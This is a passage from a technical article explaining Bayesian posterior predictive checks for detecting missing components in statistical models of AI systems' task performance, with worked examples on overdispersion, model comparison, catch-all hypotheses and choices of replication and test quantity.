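# Posterior predictive checks for finding missing components in learned models of AI behaviour

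## Simulating data from a fitted model of an AI system

A posterior predictive check is a Bayesian method for assessing whether a fitted model can generate data that look like the observed data (Rubin, *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*). The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model, computes a summary of each, such as an average or a measure of spread, and compares these values with the same summary of the real data. If the real value lies far outside the simulated range, the model leaves out something that shaped the data. Passing the check shows only that the model can generate such data, not that it must, and other models may be equally capable of generating them.

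"Model" has two meanings in AI evaluation, so this section uses the terms "system" and "fitted model". The system is the AI that produced the recorded behaviour, such as a language model or an agent built on one. The fitted model is a statistical description of that behaviour, with parameters estimated from the records.

Some fitted models relate an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Such a model might predict a 90% chance of completing a programming job that takes a skilled person five minutes, and a 30% chance for one that takes a day. Item response models, which come from educational testing, give each system an ability and each question a difficulty. A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Learning and choice models predict sequences of decisions. For a system playing repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, such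 a model might keep a value for each move, raise a move's value after it wins, and turn the three values into probabilities for the next round.

Each of these is a simplification and may leave out something that matters. A missing component is a feature of the data-generating process that the fitted model has no term for. For example, the curve for programming jobs has no term for differences in difficulty between jobs of the same length.

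### Posterior distribution and replicated data

Write y for the observed data and θ for the parameters of the model. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data at a given value of θ. The prior, p(θ), is a distribution over parameter values that the analyst chooses before taking the data into account. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ)

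The result is the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the parameter values given the data. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to one.

A posterior distribution measures how plausible each parameter value is, assuming the model's form is correct, so it does not show whether the model itself is bad. The data may be very improbable under every setting of θ, and the posterior will still concentrate, perhaps quite narrowly, on the setting that makes them least improbable. For this reason, Blei's lecture notes, *Posterior Predictive Checks* (2011), separate estimating parameters from criticizing the model.

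Criticism needs something to compare with the data, and replicated data supply it. A replicated data set, yʳᵉᵖ, has the same form as the observed one but comes out of the fitted model. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe it as the data that would appear if someone ran today's experiment again tomorrow, under the same model and with the same unknown value of θ. Since nobody knows that value, the replication has to allow for every value that remains plausible:

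p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

This is the posterior predictive distribution. The first factor under the integral is the distribution of new data at one value of θ, and the second weights it by the posterior probability of that value. Using a single best estimate of θ instead of integrating would make the replicated data sets too similar to one another, because their differences would no longer reflect uncertainty about θ.

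### The procedure

Analysts usually approximate the integral rather than solving it analytically. Software for Bayesian models already draws many parameter values from the posterior, and the check reuses them.

1. Draw a value θⱼ from the posterior distribution.
2. Simulate a complete data set yⱼʳᵉᵖ from the model at θⱼ, with as many tasks and attempts as the real one.
3. Compute the test quantity T, a number that summarises a data set, for yⱼʳᵉᵖ.
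4. After repeating these steps J times, compare the J simulated values with T(y), the value for the observed data.

A histogram of the simulated values with a line at T(y) is often the most useful form of the comparison. Gelman and colleagues recommend a plot wherever one is feasible, since it displays the size of a discrepancy as well as its rarity. The numerical summary is the posterior predictive p-value,

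p = Pr( T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y ),

which the analyst estimates by the share of the J replicated data sets whose test quantity is at least as large as the observed one. A value near 0 means that the model almost never produces so large a T, and a value near 1 that it almost always produces one at least as large. Either is a sign of misfit, though the number does not behave over repeated use as a classical p-value does.

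Software packages differ in which tail they use to compute the p-value. *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, in the documentation for the Python package ArviZ, defines the p-value as the share of simulated values less than or equal to the observed one, so a p-value of 0.02 under the definition above is about 0.98 in ArviZ.

The number of simulations also matters, at least for p-values in the middle of the range. In *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) recomputed a textbook check on Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the speed of light. The textbook had reported a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations, but a million simulations gave 0.208. If the true value is 0.208, an estimate from 200 simulations has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of that size is not very surprising, and it would rarely change anyone's mind about a model. But an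 analyst who wants to tell 0.01 from 0.03 needs thousands of simulations.

### Twenty tasks with eight attempts each

Suppose an evaluator gives a system 8 attempts at each of 20 programming tasks. The system solves 8 tasks on every attempt, 8 on none, and the remaining 4 on half of the attempts, for a total of 64 + 16 = 80 successes in 160 attempts.

The evaluator fits the simplest model that gives a success rate, in which every attempt at every task succeeds independently with the same probability θ. The likelihood is then proportional to θ⁸⁰(1 − θ)⁸⁰. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally probable, the posterior is proportional to the same expression, so it is a Beta(81, 81) distribution. It is bell-shaped and centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.039, and about 95% of its probability lies between 0.42 and 0.58.

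Now the check. A first draw from the posterior might be θ = 0.47. Simulating 8 attempts at each of 20 tasks with that probability might give these numbers of successes per task:

4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 3, 4, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 4, 5, 3, 4, 6, 3, 4

This replicated data set has 75 successes, close to the real total of 80. But its task counts are distributed very differently from the real ones, 16 of which are either 0 or 8 out of the 20. The evaluator repeats the draw and the simulation a few thousand times and computes two test quantities for each data set: the total number of successes and the variance of the 20 task counts.

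The replicated totals centre on 80 with a standard deviation of about 8.9. The standard deviation would have been 6.3 with θ fixed at 0.5, and the rest comes from uncertainty about θ. The p-value, which is the share of replicated data sets with at least 80 successes, is 0.52, so by this measure the model fits about as well as possible.

The check on the variance gives a very different result. The average count is 4 successes per task. Sixteen tasks differ from it by 4 and the other four equal it, so the observed variance is 16 × 4² / 19, or 13.5. Under the fitted model each count follows a binomial distribution with variance 8θ(1 − θ), which is about 2 when θ is near one half. The replicated variances scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. No run of practical length would produce a replicated data set with a variance as high as 13.5, so the estimated p-value is zero. A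 third quantity, the number of tasks with either no successes or eight, leads to the same conclusion and is easier to picture.

| Test quantity | Observed | Average in replicated data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total successes | 80 | 80 | 0.52 |
| Variance of the task counts | 13.5 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| Tasks solved always or never | 16 | 0.2 | about 0 |

The check on the total was bound to pass because the model has one parameter and the likelihood depends on the data only through the total. Fitting the model therefore moves θ to wherever it reproduces that total. If the system had succeeded 40 times, the posterior would have been Beta(41, 121) and the replicated totals would have averaged 40.5. In general, with s successes in 160 attempts, the average replicated total is 160(s + 1)/162, which is always less than one success away from s. The check would have passed just as easily if the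 system had solved every task on exactly 4 of its 8 attempts, so that the success counts didn't vary between tasks at all. *Posterior predictive model checking*, a chapter of an online statistics guide, warns that for binary data in general, the proportion of successes may reveal little about fit.

The model could fail the check on variance because it has only one parameter, θ, and fitting θ to the average also fixes how much the counts may vary. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the documentation for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, gives a closely similar example. It uses a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts whose variance always equals its mean, to model data from a different distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. A Poisson distribution with that mean would have a standard deviation of 2.2. The p-value is 0.49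 for the check on the mean and zero for the check on the standard deviation.

Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more than the fitted model allows. In the 20-task example, the missing component is task difficulty. Some tasks are easy for the system and others are too hard for it, but the model uses one probability for all of them. In a real evaluation, the extra variance would show that attempts at the same task share something the model leaves out, but it would not prove that this is difficulty. A faulty scoring script that rejected every attempt at certain tasks would inflate the variance in the same way.

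Leaving out difficulty matters little if the evaluator only wants to report that half of these 160 attempts succeeded, but it makes the model overestimate how often the system will solve a task at least once in eight tries. The fitted model predicts 99.5%, while the system did so on 12 of the 20 tasks, or 60%. It also makes the error bar on the success rate too small for an evaluator who wants to predict the average success rate on new tasks from the same source. The posterior standard deviation is only 0.039 because the model assumes the 160 attempts are independent, when they come from 20 tasks that differ greatly. The usual standard error computed from the 20 task averages is about 0.10, more than two and a half times as large.

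### Where the method came from

Gelman and colleagues credit the statistician Irwin Guttman with introducing posterior predictive assessment in a 1967 paper that applied the idea of a future observation to goodness-of-fit problems. George Box made a related proposal in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He described scientific learning as an alternation between criticism and estimation, and split a Bayesian model into a part for each. He used the posterior distribution for estimation and, for criticism, the distribution of data sets that the model predicts when θ is drawn from the prior.

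That choice makes the result depend heavily on the prior. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, 100 observations have an average of 5.1, and the question is whether the largest, 8.1, is too large for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean θ has a deliberately vague prior, uniform between −100,000 and 100,000. When they simulate from the posterior, the maximum exceeds 8.1 in 149 of 1,000 replicated data sets, so the observed value is only a little high. Simulating from the prior gives maxima spread from zero to about 100,000, which makes 8.1 look far too small. An analyst who chose the vague prior only so that the data would determine the estimate of θ would learn nothing about the normal distribution from the second check, though someone who meant the prior as a serious claim about where θ comes from would have reason to prefer it.

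Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave the formal Bayesian definition of the posterior predictive check. He used posterior predictive distributions of test statistics to monitor whether a model suited a fixed data set. As Blei quotes the argument, the analyst should imagine replications of the study and expect them to resemble the actual result "in relevant ways" if the model is appropriate. The analyst has to define both the replication and the test quantity that makes "relevant ways" precise.

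The 1996 paper grew out of a problem in Gelman's doctoral research on positron emission tomography, in which a ring of detectors around the head counts gamma rays and a computer reconstructs a picture of the brain from the counts. One data set had 22,464 counts to fit. The standard measure of misfit, chi-squared, adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It came to about 30,000, and anything over roughly 23,000 was grounds for rejecting the model, so the model clearly failed. But an improved model might have scored 22,000 or 20,000, and no one could say whether that was acceptable. The usual calculation subtracts the number of free parameters from the number of counts, which did not work here because the image had more unknowns than counts and the unknowns had to be non-negative. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland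 on posterior predictive checks*, recalled that he thought of averaging over the posterior distribution to get a comparison distribution for chi-squared. Rubin, his thesis advisor, recognised this as a check of the kind in the 1984 paper. Several journals rejected the resulting article before *Statistica Sinica* published it.

Gelman, Meng and Stern widened the class of test quantities. In Rubin's formulation, T depends only on the data, but they allowed a quantity D(y, θ) that also depends on the parameters, such as the chi-squared distance between the counts in y and those expected under θ. For each draw θⱼ, the analyst computes D for the observed data and for the replicated data. The p-value is the share of draws in which the replicated value is at least as large as the observed one. The analyst therefore doesn't have to refit the model to every replicated data set to measure its distance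 from the best fit.

In one application, Gelman and colleagues checked a model of deaths among insurance policyholders aged 35 to 64. The model assumed that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. The chi-squared check gave a p-value of 6.3%, which is suggestive at most. A plot of nine replicated data sets beside the real one was more informative, because it showed that the replicated death rates at the later ages were mostly higher than the observed ones. The researchers thought it very likely that the insurer had screened out some of the high-risk older people, and the model had no term for this screening.

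## Why checks are needed when the possible models cannot be listed

The researchers who checked the insurance model found signs of screening even though they had no rival model that included screening. In Bayesian model comparison, by contrast, the analyst lists several models, computes the probability of each given the data, and rejects one only when another on the list does better. This is a sound way to choose if the true process is on the list. If it isn't, one of the listed models still wins, often with a probability close to one.

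### Closed, complete and open model spaces

*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) summarises the standard distinction between three kinds of model space, which Bernardo and Smith drew in a 1994 book. In a closed model space, one of the listed models is the true process, though nobody knows which. In a complete model space, the true process is not on the list, but the analyst can write down a "belief model" that describes it or comes close. In an open model space, the true process is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down, because it is too hard to conceive or compute, or because they lack the time or expertise.

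An evaluator of AI systems could meet all three situations. The model space is closed for a colleague who has to work out which of two learning rules she used to generate artificial records. It is complete if her team trusts a very large model with terms for every task, prompt and tool, but compares only smaller models because the large one is slow. It is open if the records come from a real language model, whose successes and failures nobody can fully explain.

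Statisticians don't entirely agree on the boundary between the complete and open cases. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) uses "open" only for processes that nobody can conceptualise, while *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) defines the complete case without a true model and requires only a reference model that the analyst trusts.

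When the model space is closed, a model's prior probability is the probability that it is the true one. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) argues that it makes no sense to speak of such a probability when the space is not closed. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a logical tension in assigning probabilities to models known to be false but, like most of the literature, assumes that its readers are comfortable doing so. Software makes it easy to assign these probabilities without noticing. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior Predictive Checking* (2024), standard packages for averaging models spread prior probability over the listed models by default, on the assumption that the true one is among them.

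### Why a winning model can still be a bad one

For a list of models M₁, M₂ and so on, Bayes' theorem gives

p(Mₖ | y) = p(Mₖ) p(y | Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(Mⱼ) p(y | Mⱼ)

Here p(y | Mₖ) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that model Mₖ assigns to the observed data after averaging over the prior for its parameters. The sum in the denominator covers only the listed models, so their posterior probabilities add up to one even if all of them describe the data badly.

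Suppose that model A has a log marginal likelihood of −500 and model B has −510, with equal prior probabilities. The data favour A by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,026, so A's posterior probability is 0.99995. Now suppose that a model C, which nobody has thought of, has a log marginal likelihood of −400. If C had been included with the same prior probability, A's posterior probability would have been about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. We can't tell from the 0.99995 that a much better model is missing, because it depends only on the difference between −500 and −510. Values of −5,000 and −5,010 would have produced the same probability.

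The analyst also can't tell from −500 alone that it is too low. Log marginal likelihoods have no absolute scale, since they fall as the data become more numerous or noisier. If a system has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, even the exactly correct model assigns 160 results a log probability of 160 × ln(1/2), or −110.9.

The example of 20 tasks with eight attempts each shows the same thing with real models. Model A is now the single-rate model fitted there. Model B fixes the rate at 70%, perhaps because the developer advertised that figure. Model C gives each task its own unknown rate with a uniform prior. If only A and B are listed and they have equal prior probabilities, A's posterior probability is much higher than B's.

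| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Posterior probability, A and B listed | Posterior probability, all three listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one unknown rate | −113.2 | 0.99999 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| B: rate fixed at 70% | −124.9 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| C: one rate per task | −60.9 | not listed | almost 1 |

The variance check in that example exposed model A's failure using only A and the data. An evaluator who had never considered separate rates would still have learned that something was wrong with how A handled differences between tasks. She would have learned nothing from a check on the total, so a check without a rival model still depends on choosing a good test quantity. She would also still have to build the better model herself.

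Collecting more data doesn't help the comparison. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe what happens to a posterior distribution when the truth lies outside its range. Let d(θ) be the average amount of log probability that the model at θ loses per observation compared with the true process, and let d* be the smallest loss available. After n observations, under fairly mild conditions,

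p(θ | y) ≈ p(θ) exp{−n(d(θ) − d*)}

The same logic applies to whole models. If A loses 1.00 per observation and B loses 1.01, then 1,000 observations favour A by a factor of e¹⁰, which again gives it a probability of 0.99995. Another 1,000 observations would square that factor without bringing A any closer to the truth. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) points out that analysts who average the predictions of several models, weighted by posterior probability, therefore end up using only the closest model. That model may still be far from the truth. Gelman and Shalizi add that the damage to the quantities a researcher cares about can range from none to severe, and the researcher cannot tell which from the posterior.

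The 2017 paper proposes stacking as an alternative, in which the analyst chooses the weights that make the models' combined prediction most accurate on data left out of the fit. Stacking does not assume that any listed model is true, so it is better suited to cases where the possible models cannot all be listed. But the weights still add up to one, and they show only which mixture of the listed models predicts best.

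### Could anyone complete the list for an AI system?

Gelman and Shalizi write mainly about social science, and they report that they have never seen a model in that field that came close to including every systematic influence. However many specifications they consider, there are always others they had not thought of. AI evaluators can give more specific reasons to doubt that their lists of models are complete, though some of these reasons are weaker than they look.

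One reason is that behaviour depends on circumstances. A language model's success on a task may change with the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the sampling temperature (which controls how random its output is) and earlier text in the conversation. People are also affected by the wording of a question, their equipment and how tired they are, but an AI system is easier to study in one respect, because an evaluator can fix the whole set-up and start every attempt from an identical state. If no memory is carried over and the environment doesn't change, attempts at a single task under a fixed set-up behave like tosses of one biased coin, so an evaluator who wants only the success rate on that task has a closed model space.

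The possible models can no longer be listed when an evaluator wants to predict results for other prompts, tools or tasks, because she then has to assume how the success rate varies over a collection that nobody can enumerate. Access to the network's internals would help a little. It might show, for instance, that two differently worded prompts lead to nearly identical processing, so she can treat them as one. But it wouldn't shorten the list of possible prompts. And if the agent uses a website as a tool and the owner redesigns it halfway through the evaluation, the network's internals would reveal nothing about the website.

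A developer can also replace the network behind a product name with a retrained one, and a model fitted to the old version's records has no term for the change. People change too, through practice, ageing and even taking the test, and psychologists can't prevent this. But a network with fixed weights doesn't learn from being tested unless the developer gives it some form of memory. Retraining is therefore a poor reason to call the model space open when studying one dated version of a system, but a good one when predicting how the next version will behave. Access to the weights, or just a reliable version number, would rule out an unannounced replacement but wouldn't show how a future version will behave.

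The most fundamental reason the possible models cannot be listed is that the mechanism is too large to write down as a candidate. This is even more true for humans, since nobody can read out the connections in a living brain. But the developer of an AI system has a full description of the network in its weights and code, so the developer's model space is arguably complete by the definition in *Bayesian Aggregation*, at least for the part of the behaviour that the network produces. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies has an open model space.

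But the full description is of little use as a candidate model. The probability of success on a long task is a sum over every transcript the system might produce, and the practical way to estimate it is to run the system many times, which repeats the evaluation. Access to internals would shorten the work only if researchers could compress what they find into something much smaller than the network. Readers disagree about how far they can do this in the comments on *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, an online essay about the internal workings of AI systems. One argues that researchers who look inside neural networks keep finding a good deal of relatively simple structure, while another, who has done such work, reports a different experience. The first concedes that the structure often doesn't match what people had guessed beforehand. If so, a list of models written before anyone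 looked inside would often have lacked the right one, even if it was simple.

### Is checking part of Bayesian inference?

On the usual view of Bayesian statistics, all learning consists of using data to update prior probabilities to posterior ones. Gelman and Shalizi argue that checking has to lie outside this procedure. An analyst who only updates can never adopt a hypothesis outside the initial list, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data are. A classical theorem guarantees that the posterior will converge on the truth, but only with prior probability one, and only if the prior covers the truth. An analyst whose list omits the truth would not notice the failure, because the data sets on which convergence fails have probability zero under that same prior.

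Working scientists don't believe their lists of possible models are complete. In Gelman and Shalizi's account, they check a model against the data and may reject it even when they have no replacement. Around 1900, for example, the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect showed that Newtonian physics had problems, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed.

In the 1990s, Gelman and King had followed the same process on a smaller scale when they studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. Their initial model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. When they plotted the data against the fitted lines, they saw that earlier bias predicted later bias much more strongly in states that had not redrawn their districts. They rejected the constant-effect model on this evidence, before they had an alternative to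 compare it with. They then fitted a model with different slopes and reached a different conclusion, that redistricting mainly brings the bias closer to zero rather than favouring either party.

The *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology* published the argument in 2013 with five replies. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts need checks, because a posterior distribution shows only which parameter values are less bad than others. But he wants analysts to follow a check by adding a parameter for the suspected structure and estimating the expanded model with ordinary Bayesian methods. He suggests that even looking at a plot might count as Bayesian if human perception works by weighing possible patterns against prior knowledge, as some cognitive scientists propose.

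His main evidence is two worked examples. In the first, he generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with occasional extreme values and fitted a straight line with normally distributed noise. The points visibly curved away from the line. He measured this curvature by adding up how far the two end points lay above the line and subtracting the same sum for the two middle points. The p-value was 0.116, which would not lead most analysts to reject the line. But when he added a curvature parameter to the model and allowed for extreme values, the estimated curvature was about 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. In the second example, he looked for a fault in the expanded model, which had generated the data. He picked out stretches of points that seemed to twist away from the curve and used them to construct a test quantity with a p-value of 0.032.

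The second case rightly warns against choosing a test quantity because it makes a model look bad. The first is weaker evidence against these checks than it seems, since the curvature measure used only four of the 50 points, and the extreme values had inflated the noise in the fitted line. Counting how many points lay above the line at the ends and in the middle might well have caught the curve. Kruschke's remedy is also incomplete, because he knew which parameter to add from seeing the curvature in a plot, and after adding it he could again learn only which parameter values of the larger model were less bad. His remedy does estimate the size of the missing effect, with its uncertainty, which a p-value does not.

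Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, grant that comparing real and simulated data might itself be a form of Bayesian inference. They illustrate the difficulty with this view by imagining an artificial intelligence programmed to do Bayesian data analysis. It could easily fit models, and could perhaps expand them from a set of basic components. But they could not say how it would judge whether simulated data looked wrong without a "homunculus" inside it to do the looking.

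Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also accept the criticism of the usual view but want to keep Bayesian updating at the centre of inference. Their "humble" Bayesian computes posterior probabilities and uses checks to decide whether those probabilities can support conclusions about the real world. They object in particular to Gelman and Shalizi's treatment of a prior as a device for stabilising estimates rather than a genuine probability distribution. If the analyst doesn't take the prior seriously, it is unclear what the posterior means or what a failed simulation refutes. Gelman and Shalizi concede in their rejoinder that refusing to commit to a prior gives up an opportunity to refute it.

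In the calculation with models A and B, a humble Bayesian can keep the 0.99995 as a statement of relative support: the data favour A over B by 22,026 to one, and a check must show whether A is good enough for that to matter. Gelman and Shalizi wouldn't report the number, because it depends too heavily on details of the priors that hardly affect anything else. The earlier example of 100 observations with an average of 5.1 supports their objection. Narrowing the vague prior for the mean from ±100,000 to ±100 leaves the estimate of the mean practically unchanged, but it multiplies the marginal likelihood by 1,000 and so changes the model's odds relative to any rival by the same factor.

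Checking a model outside the rules of Bayesian updating also has drawbacks. There is no agreed rule for how large a discrepancy must be before the analyst acts, which Gelman and Shalizi admit is a gap in both their practice and their philosophy. Senn (2013), in *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi*, asks what the final analysis means if a simple model passes its check and the analyst then uses it as if it had been certain from the start. The data were also compatible with a richer model, so the reported uncertainty is too small. Gelman and Shalizi accept this in their rejoinder and say that nobody knows how much it matters. It could matter a good deal for an evaluator, because a model with one success rate might pass its check on a small pilot study and then give error bars that are much too narrow.

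### Adding "something else" to the list

AI forecasters have often left the actual outcome off their list of possibilities. The *Memo on the grain of truth problem* gives the example of Eric Drexler, who in 2019 expected many specialised AI services, whereas large language models turned out to be generalists. To allow for such surprises, an analyst might reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", which is true whenever every named model is false. Adding this hypothesis makes the list complete by definition.

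To update the probability of the catch-all, the analyst needs the probability of the data if "something else" is true, but there is no definite distribution from which to compute it. Suppose she gives A and B prior probabilities of 0.45 each and the catch-all 0.10, and A and B have log marginal likelihoods of −500 and −510, as before. If she assigns the catch-all a log marginal likelihood of −510, its posterior probability is about 0.00001. At −500 it is 0.18, and at −490 it is 0.9998. The catch-all's posterior probability therefore depends almost entirely on a number she made up. Gelman and Shalizi make the related point that even if someone could calculate the right number, the catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially rather than add a small correction.

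A catch-all also predicts nothing. *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* argues this about whether advanced AI systems will run explicit search processes internally, meaning that they look through possible actions for one that achieves a goal. The essay considers it much more likely that they will do something stranger. But that hypothesis is probable because it covers a huge range of possibilities, so it gives no definite expectation about what a system will do. An evaluator likewise can't simulate replicated data from "something else", or use it to estimate the chance that an agent will finish a day-long job. Keeping it on the list makes her stated confidence in A more honest, but she still needs A, or some other definite model, to make a prediction that could fail.

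The essay recommends building several specific models that are probably wrong and trusting a prediction more when they all agree on it. One commenter replies that this works where the situation already constrains behaviour, as training constrains an agent to achieve its objective, but works badly for questions such as the far future, where equally plausible models disagree widely. Models can also agree on a wrong prediction because they all leave out the same thing. In the 20-task example, all models with a single success rate near one half would overestimate how often the system solves a task at least once.

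### Making the model very flexible

Schervish's 1995 textbook, which Gelman and Shalizi quote, gives the orthodox reply that an analyst willing to consider models outside the current space should enlarge the space and compute the posterior over the larger one. The furthest extension is a nonparametric model, in which the number of parameters grows with the data. For example, instead of assuming that an agent's success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, an evaluator could put a prior on all smooth curves and infer the shape from the data. Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2023), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, note that Bayesian neural networks behave in much the same way because they have so many parameters. Such models can capture a plateau or a sudden drop even if nobody had listed it as a possibility.

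The priors of flexible models are harder to defend. Bürkner and colleagues observe that analysts usually choose the prior for a neural network's weights for computational convenience, because hardly anyone knows what the weights should be. In ordinary models with plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated studies if the model is correct. Gelman and Shalizi warn that this guarantee fails for infinite-dimensional models, so the evaluator can't assume that the stated uncertainty is accurate. Several flexible curves may also fit the same records equally well but give different predictions for longer tasks.

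Flexible models also make assumptions, such as that observations are independent given the curve. Suppose the 20 tasks all take a skilled person about an hour. A model that allows any smooth curve of success against task length would still give them all nearly the same success rate, because it distinguishes tasks only by length. It would fail the variance check, as the single-rate model did. To fix it, someone would have to think of letting the success rate vary between tasks of the same length, and the failed check would give them a reason to.

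## Choosing what to simulate and what to compare

Before running a check, an evaluator has to decide what each simulated data set will repeat and which number to compute from it. The first decision was trivial for the single-rate model of 20 tasks because that model has no task-specific parameters. Most models in AI evaluation do. For these models, the evaluator can simulate the same tasks again or new ones, and a model that passes one check may fail the other.

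### New attempts, new tasks or new systems

Suppose that several systems each make a number of attempts at the same tasks. In an item response model, the log-odds of success are the difference between the ability aₛ of system s and the difficulty bₜ of task t:

log( pₛₜ / (1 − pₛₜ) ) = aₛ − bₜ

The difficulties come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the abilities from one with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. μ, σ and τ are hyperparameters, because they describe the whole population of tasks or systems. Each draw from the posterior distribution contains a value for every ability, difficulty and hyperparameter. The evaluator can keep all of these values when she simulates, or keep the hyperparameters and redraw some of the rest.

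| What the simulation repeats | Values kept | Values redrawn | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempts by the same systems at the same tasks | All of them | None | Memory between attempts, lapses, tasks that suit one system but not another |
| New tasks for the same systems | Abilities, μ and σ | Difficulties | Difficulties that form clusters or include extreme values |
| New systems on the same tasks | Difficulties and τ | Abilities | Abilities that cluster by developer or rise with release date |

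Gelman and colleagues use the term "mixed predictive replication" for a simulation that keeps the hyperparameters but redraws the parameters below them. Medical statisticians face the same choice with patients. *Goodness-of-Fit Checks for Joint Models* (2026) distinguishes checks on the people in a study from checks on new people from the same population. The first kind draws each person's individual effects from the posterior given their own records, while the second draws them from the population distribution.

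This choice can matter a lot. Suppose one system makes 200 attempts at each of 20 tasks, succeeding 40 times on each of ten hard tasks and 160 times on each of ten easy ones. The fitted model gives each task its own success rate with a uniform prior, which assumes that all success rates are equally common among tasks. The evaluator uses the number of tasks with between 80 and 120 successes as the test quantity, which is zero in the real data.

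If she simulates new attempts at the same tasks, almost every replicated data set also has no tasks in the middle range, because after 200 attempts the posterior for each rate is concentrated near 20% or 80%. If she simulates new tasks, she draws new rates from the uniform distribution, and about a fifth of the tasks land in the middle range. Only about 1% of these replicated data sets have no tasks there. She can therefore see only from the second check that the model is missing the division of tasks into two kinds.

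The same thing happens with systems. Suppose six successive releases from one developer each score higher than the one before. If the evaluator keeps the six abilities, the replicated scores mostly rise in the same order and she learns nothing. If she redraws them, all orders are equally likely, so ignoring ties, only one replicated data set in 720 has the scores in order of release. The model has no term for release date, and that omission would matter a great deal to someone using it to predict the next release. With only two or three systems, this check would be nearly useless, because the data constrain τ so little that almost any set of scores would look normal.

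Some criticism of posterior predictive checks concerns the choice of what to simulate. Bayarri and Castellanos wanted to check the population level of hierarchical models, and warned that some methods can be too conservative to detect clearly inappropriate models. They recommended fixing the hyperparameters at their best estimates and drawing new groups. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, replied that this is nearly the same as a posterior predictive check with redrawn group parameters. He suspected that their method did well because it simulated new groups, and that using single best estimates was a drawback, since some data sets provide no good estimate.

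In both versions, the groups being tested still influence the hyperparameters. Another reply to the same article, *Comment* (2008), proposes estimating the hyperparameters without one group's data and then simulating that group. An evaluator could do this for each system in turn, but it would take more computing and produce a separate p-value for every system.

The right version depends on the purpose. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) treats predicting new data from existing groups and predicting new data from new groups as different uses of a model, which may do well at one and badly at the other. An evaluator should keep the difficulties to predict whether a system will repeat its performance on a fixed regression suite, and redraw them to predict its success on next month's tasks.

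She also has to reproduce how she collected the data. If she let an agent retry each task until it succeeded or had failed five times, the simulation has to stop by the same rule. Otherwise a replicated data set might contain tasks with several successes, which the real data cannot, and the model would fail a check for a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

### Quantities that are bound to pass

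A test quantity that the parameters were fitted to will pass, unless a strong prior or a constraint stops the parameters from following the data. The total number of successes passed in the 20-task example for this reason. The item response model has many more such quantities. Let yₛₜ be the number of successes of system s in n attempts at task t. The log-likelihood changes with the system's ability at the rate

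Σₜ (yₛₜ − n pₛₜ)

At the best-fitting values this sum is zero, so the expected total for each system equals its observed total. The same is true for each task. The priors pull the estimates slightly towards the population average, but the match remains close when there is plenty of data. A plot of observed against simulated scores for every system will therefore show excellent agreement, but this isn't evidence that the model is right about anything else.

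Redrawing the difficulties makes only some of these quantities informative again. The variance of the task totals will probably still pass, because the fit has adjusted σ to the spread of the difficulties, but the shape of their distribution may not. ArviZ, following *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017), recommends test quantities that are "orthogonal" to the model's parameters, meaning roughly that fitting the parameters does not fix the quantities. Skewness would be such a quantity for a normal distribution, which has parameters for its mean and standard deviation but is always symmetric.

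### Quantities that depend on the parameters

Some features of the data are easiest to define relative to the model's own predictions. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a system sometimes fails tasks that are well within its ability. She could count failures on tasks with a predicted success rate above 95%, but which tasks those are depends on the parameters. She therefore uses a quantity D(y, θ) and recalculates it for every posterior draw:

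1. Find the tasks that have a predicted success rate above 95% at this draw.
2. Count the real failures on those tasks.
3. Simulate new attempts at them with the same parameters and count the simulated failures.

One draw might put 50 tasks on the list, with 19 real failures and 7 simulated ones. The next might put 46 on it, with 16 real failures and 9 simulated ones. The real count changes because the list does, even though the data stay the same. If the simulated count almost never reaches the real one, the model lacks a lapse rate or something that acts like one.

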